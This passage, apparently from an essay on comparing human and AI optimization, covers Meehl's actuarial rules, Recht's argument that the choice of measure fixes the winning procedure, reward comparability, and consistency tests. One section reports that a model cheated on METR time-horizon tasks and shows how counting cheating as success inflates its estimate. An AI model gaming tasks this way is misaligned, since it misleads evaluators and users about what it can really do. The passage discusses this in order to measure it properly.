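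The incident also isn't evidence that the agents are optimizers by nature and people aren't. A long, coordinated effort is consistent with either an optimizer in process or a group carrying out familiar routines. The fire crews who worked for a week at the oil pumping station had a single aim, but their officers compared options at fewer than half of their decision points.

### When the measure picks the winner

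Performance looks easier to compare, because a person and a system can take the same test and have their scores compared. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl asked whether experts or statistical rules better predicted outcomes such as whether a prisoner would reoffend on parole. He concluded that the rules would never do worse. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reviews the evidence since then, which largely supports him. One analysis of 136 comparisons found that the rules did clearly better in 46 per cent and about equally well in 48 per cent, while the experts did clearly better in less than 6 per cent.

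One of the earliest rules was a simple count. In the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave each prisoner in Illinois a point for each of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points reoffended, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

Recht thinks the rules win almost by definition. His argument goes like this:

1. The expert and the rule receive the same data about each case, in a form that a machine can read.
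2. The contest allows only a few possible outcomes, and the judges decide in advance how to score each prediction.
3. Cases with identical data must get identical predictions.
4. So the best prediction for a group of identical cases depends only on how often the outcome happens in that group and on the scoring.
5. The winner is whoever has the best average score.
6. If the future resembles the past, a rule that uses past rates will be close to the best possible.

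In symbols, let q be the share of a group in which the outcome happens, and let S(p, 1) and S(p, 0) be the penalties for predicting p when it does and doesn't happen. The best prediction is the p that minimizes

*q × S(p, 1) + (1 − q) × S(p, 0)*

and nothing about any individual in the group appears in that formula.

Suppose a parole board hears 100 cases and uses a rule based on one cue, whether the prisoner had a job before his arrest. Sixty prisoners did, and the rule predicts that they will stay out of trouble, which is right for 42 of them (70 per cent). It predicts that the other 40 will reoffend, which is right for 32 of them (80 per cent). The rule gets 74 of the 100 cases right.

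Now suppose an experienced judge follows the rule except for ten men who had jobs but give her a bad feeling. If her feeling carries no information, seven of the ten will stay out of trouble, as the rule predicted. She gains three correct predictions, loses seven and ends up with 70. She would have done better to ignore the feeling, though she will probably remember the three men she was right about.

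Meehl's most famous example shows when departing from a rule helps. A table of past behaviour gives Professor Glotz a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the table. If the judge had similar information about her ten men, and eight of them did reoffend, she would gain the eight cases the rule got wrong, lose the two it got right and finish with 80 correct. For a yes-or-no prediction scored this way, departing from the rule improves the score whenever the departures are right more than half the time.

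Meehl accepted that experts can notice decisive facts that an actuarial table leaves out, such as a broken leg. He said that somebody should count how often an expert is right when she says a case is different, and that we should ignore her if the table still does better. This is good advice for comparing average accuracy, but it requires enough of these cases to count, and an expert who sees only one a year may not see enough in her career to show whether we should trust her.

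The scoring matters as much as the data. Suppose the board decides that releasing a man who reoffends is five times as bad as keeping in a man who wouldn't have. The rule releases 60 men, and 18 of them reoffend, which adds 90 penalty points. It keeps in 40, and eight of them would not have reoffended, which adds 8.

| Policy | Right out of 100 | Cost under the new scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the job rule | 74 | 98 |
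| Keep everyone in | 50 | 50 |

The policy that looked no better than a coin toss now easily does better, although the prisoners haven't changed. Recht calls this metrical determinism, meaning that whoever chooses the measure also implicitly chooses the best procedure.

The measure doesn't fully explain the result, however. An expert who knew the rates could tie with the rule, so the fact that experts usually don't is still a discovery about people. Statistical rules can also fail. Recht notes that medical risk scores may stop working well within years because the patients change, yet stay in use for decades. The argument does show that a contest over averages, with fixed data and a short list of outcomes, favors whatever is best at using rates. A trained system has an advantage in such a contest because its developers can train it on the same score. Neither the system nor the expert gets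 credit for noticing that the board has asked the wrong question.

### How to score a system that cheats

METR's time horizons show how much a score can depend on a single scoring rule. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which sometimes cheated on the tasks. The estimate was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. METR didn't regard the results as robust.

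An invented example shows how the gap arises. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves three properly, cheats on four and fails three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30 per cent and its horizon is probably shorter than 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70 per cent and the horizon is probably longer. Long tasks are scarce, so once the success rate stays above one half on most of them, the horizon has to be estimated by extending a curve well beyond the data.

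The right way to score depends on the question. Someone who wants to know whether the model can do a programmer's job should count cheating as failure, because an employer wouldn't pay for a program that only fools the tests. Someone who wants to know how well the model can reach a target by any means may learn more from the larger figure. But a comparison with people has to apply the same rules to both. If a human programmer's time counts only when she solves the task honestly, then using the 270-hour figure means comparing her with a model that is allowed to cheat.

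### Rewards without a common unit

Some researchers want to compare how well people and machines pursue their own goals, which requires more than a shared score. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Joseph Chen (2026) concludes that defining intelligence as success at maximizing reward doesn't work for comparing people with AI systems. Chen distinguishes external rewards, such as points or sweets, from internal ones, such as dopamine release in the brain.

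External rewards mean different things to different participants. A person playing a puzzle game may give up some points to enjoy herself, while the developers of an AI system have probably designed it for the highest score. If the system wins, this may show only that the person wanted something else. A famous experiment on patience had the same problem, because it offered children more marshmallows for waiting, and some children don't like marshmallows. Chen's description of the AI system is also too simple, because a finished model needn't pursue the score its developers trained it on.

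Internal rewards are no easier to compare. Researchers can record the total reward an AI system receives in training, but nobody can read a corresponding total from a person's brain. Appetite and the desire for sleep can't substitute for each other, and even someone who measured both would need a way to convert one into the other.

Utility functions don't put a person and a model on a common scale. The tenant's utilities for the near flat, the far flat and her present room were 1, 0.7 and 0, but 100, 70 and 0 would describe her choices equally well. A model's utilities can be rescaled in the same way. If a model gains 5 units from some outcome and the tenant gains 3, those numbers don't show which of them gained more, because we could multiply all of either one's utilities by ten without changing what either chooses.

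Chen mentions that an experimenter can avoid this difficulty by assuming that every participant wants the external reward. She can then compare scores fairly, but the scores measure how well the participants solve a problem, not how well they get what they want.

### Comparisons that survive

A researcher can still compare how consistent people and models are by giving both the same choices. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which ChatGPT made more coherent budget decisions than human subjects in several areas of life. Maximizing a function therefore describes ChatGPT's decisions about those budgets better than the human subjects' decisions. As with the Dutch adults, a researcher can infer little from consistency about how anyone chose, and ChatGPT may have learned from economics textbooks what a consistent answer looks like.

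Comparing repeated attempts is harder. A researcher can give a model the same question 30 times, with no record of earlier attempts unless she supplies one. A person remembers the question and may repeat an answer to seem consistent. Tversky had students make repeated choices between lotteries over five weeks, but that spacing wouldn't work for a science problem, because a student might look up the answer. Asking 30 people once each would instead measure how much people differ. A fairer design would give the person and the model a series of similar but not identical problems and check whether each makes the same kind of mistake.

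Researchers can also compare performance on a stated task if they say what information each side had, how long each took, and what counted as cheating. The result applies only to that task and that scoring. A hospital that wants to predict which patients will return within a month can reasonably prefer a program with a better record on similar patients. Letting the program choose their treatment would be a different decision, because prediction accuracy doesn't measure whether anybody explained the options or asked what the patient wanted.

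The most useful comparison for deciding whether people or models optimize may be how quickly each responds when the objective changes. The tenant and the letting agent differed in this way once the tenant could work from home. Each participant's earlier choices provide the baseline, so the researcher doesn't need a common unit of reward. The researcher would have to use unfamiliar rules, because a model trained on a lot of text may already have a practised answer for people who work from home.
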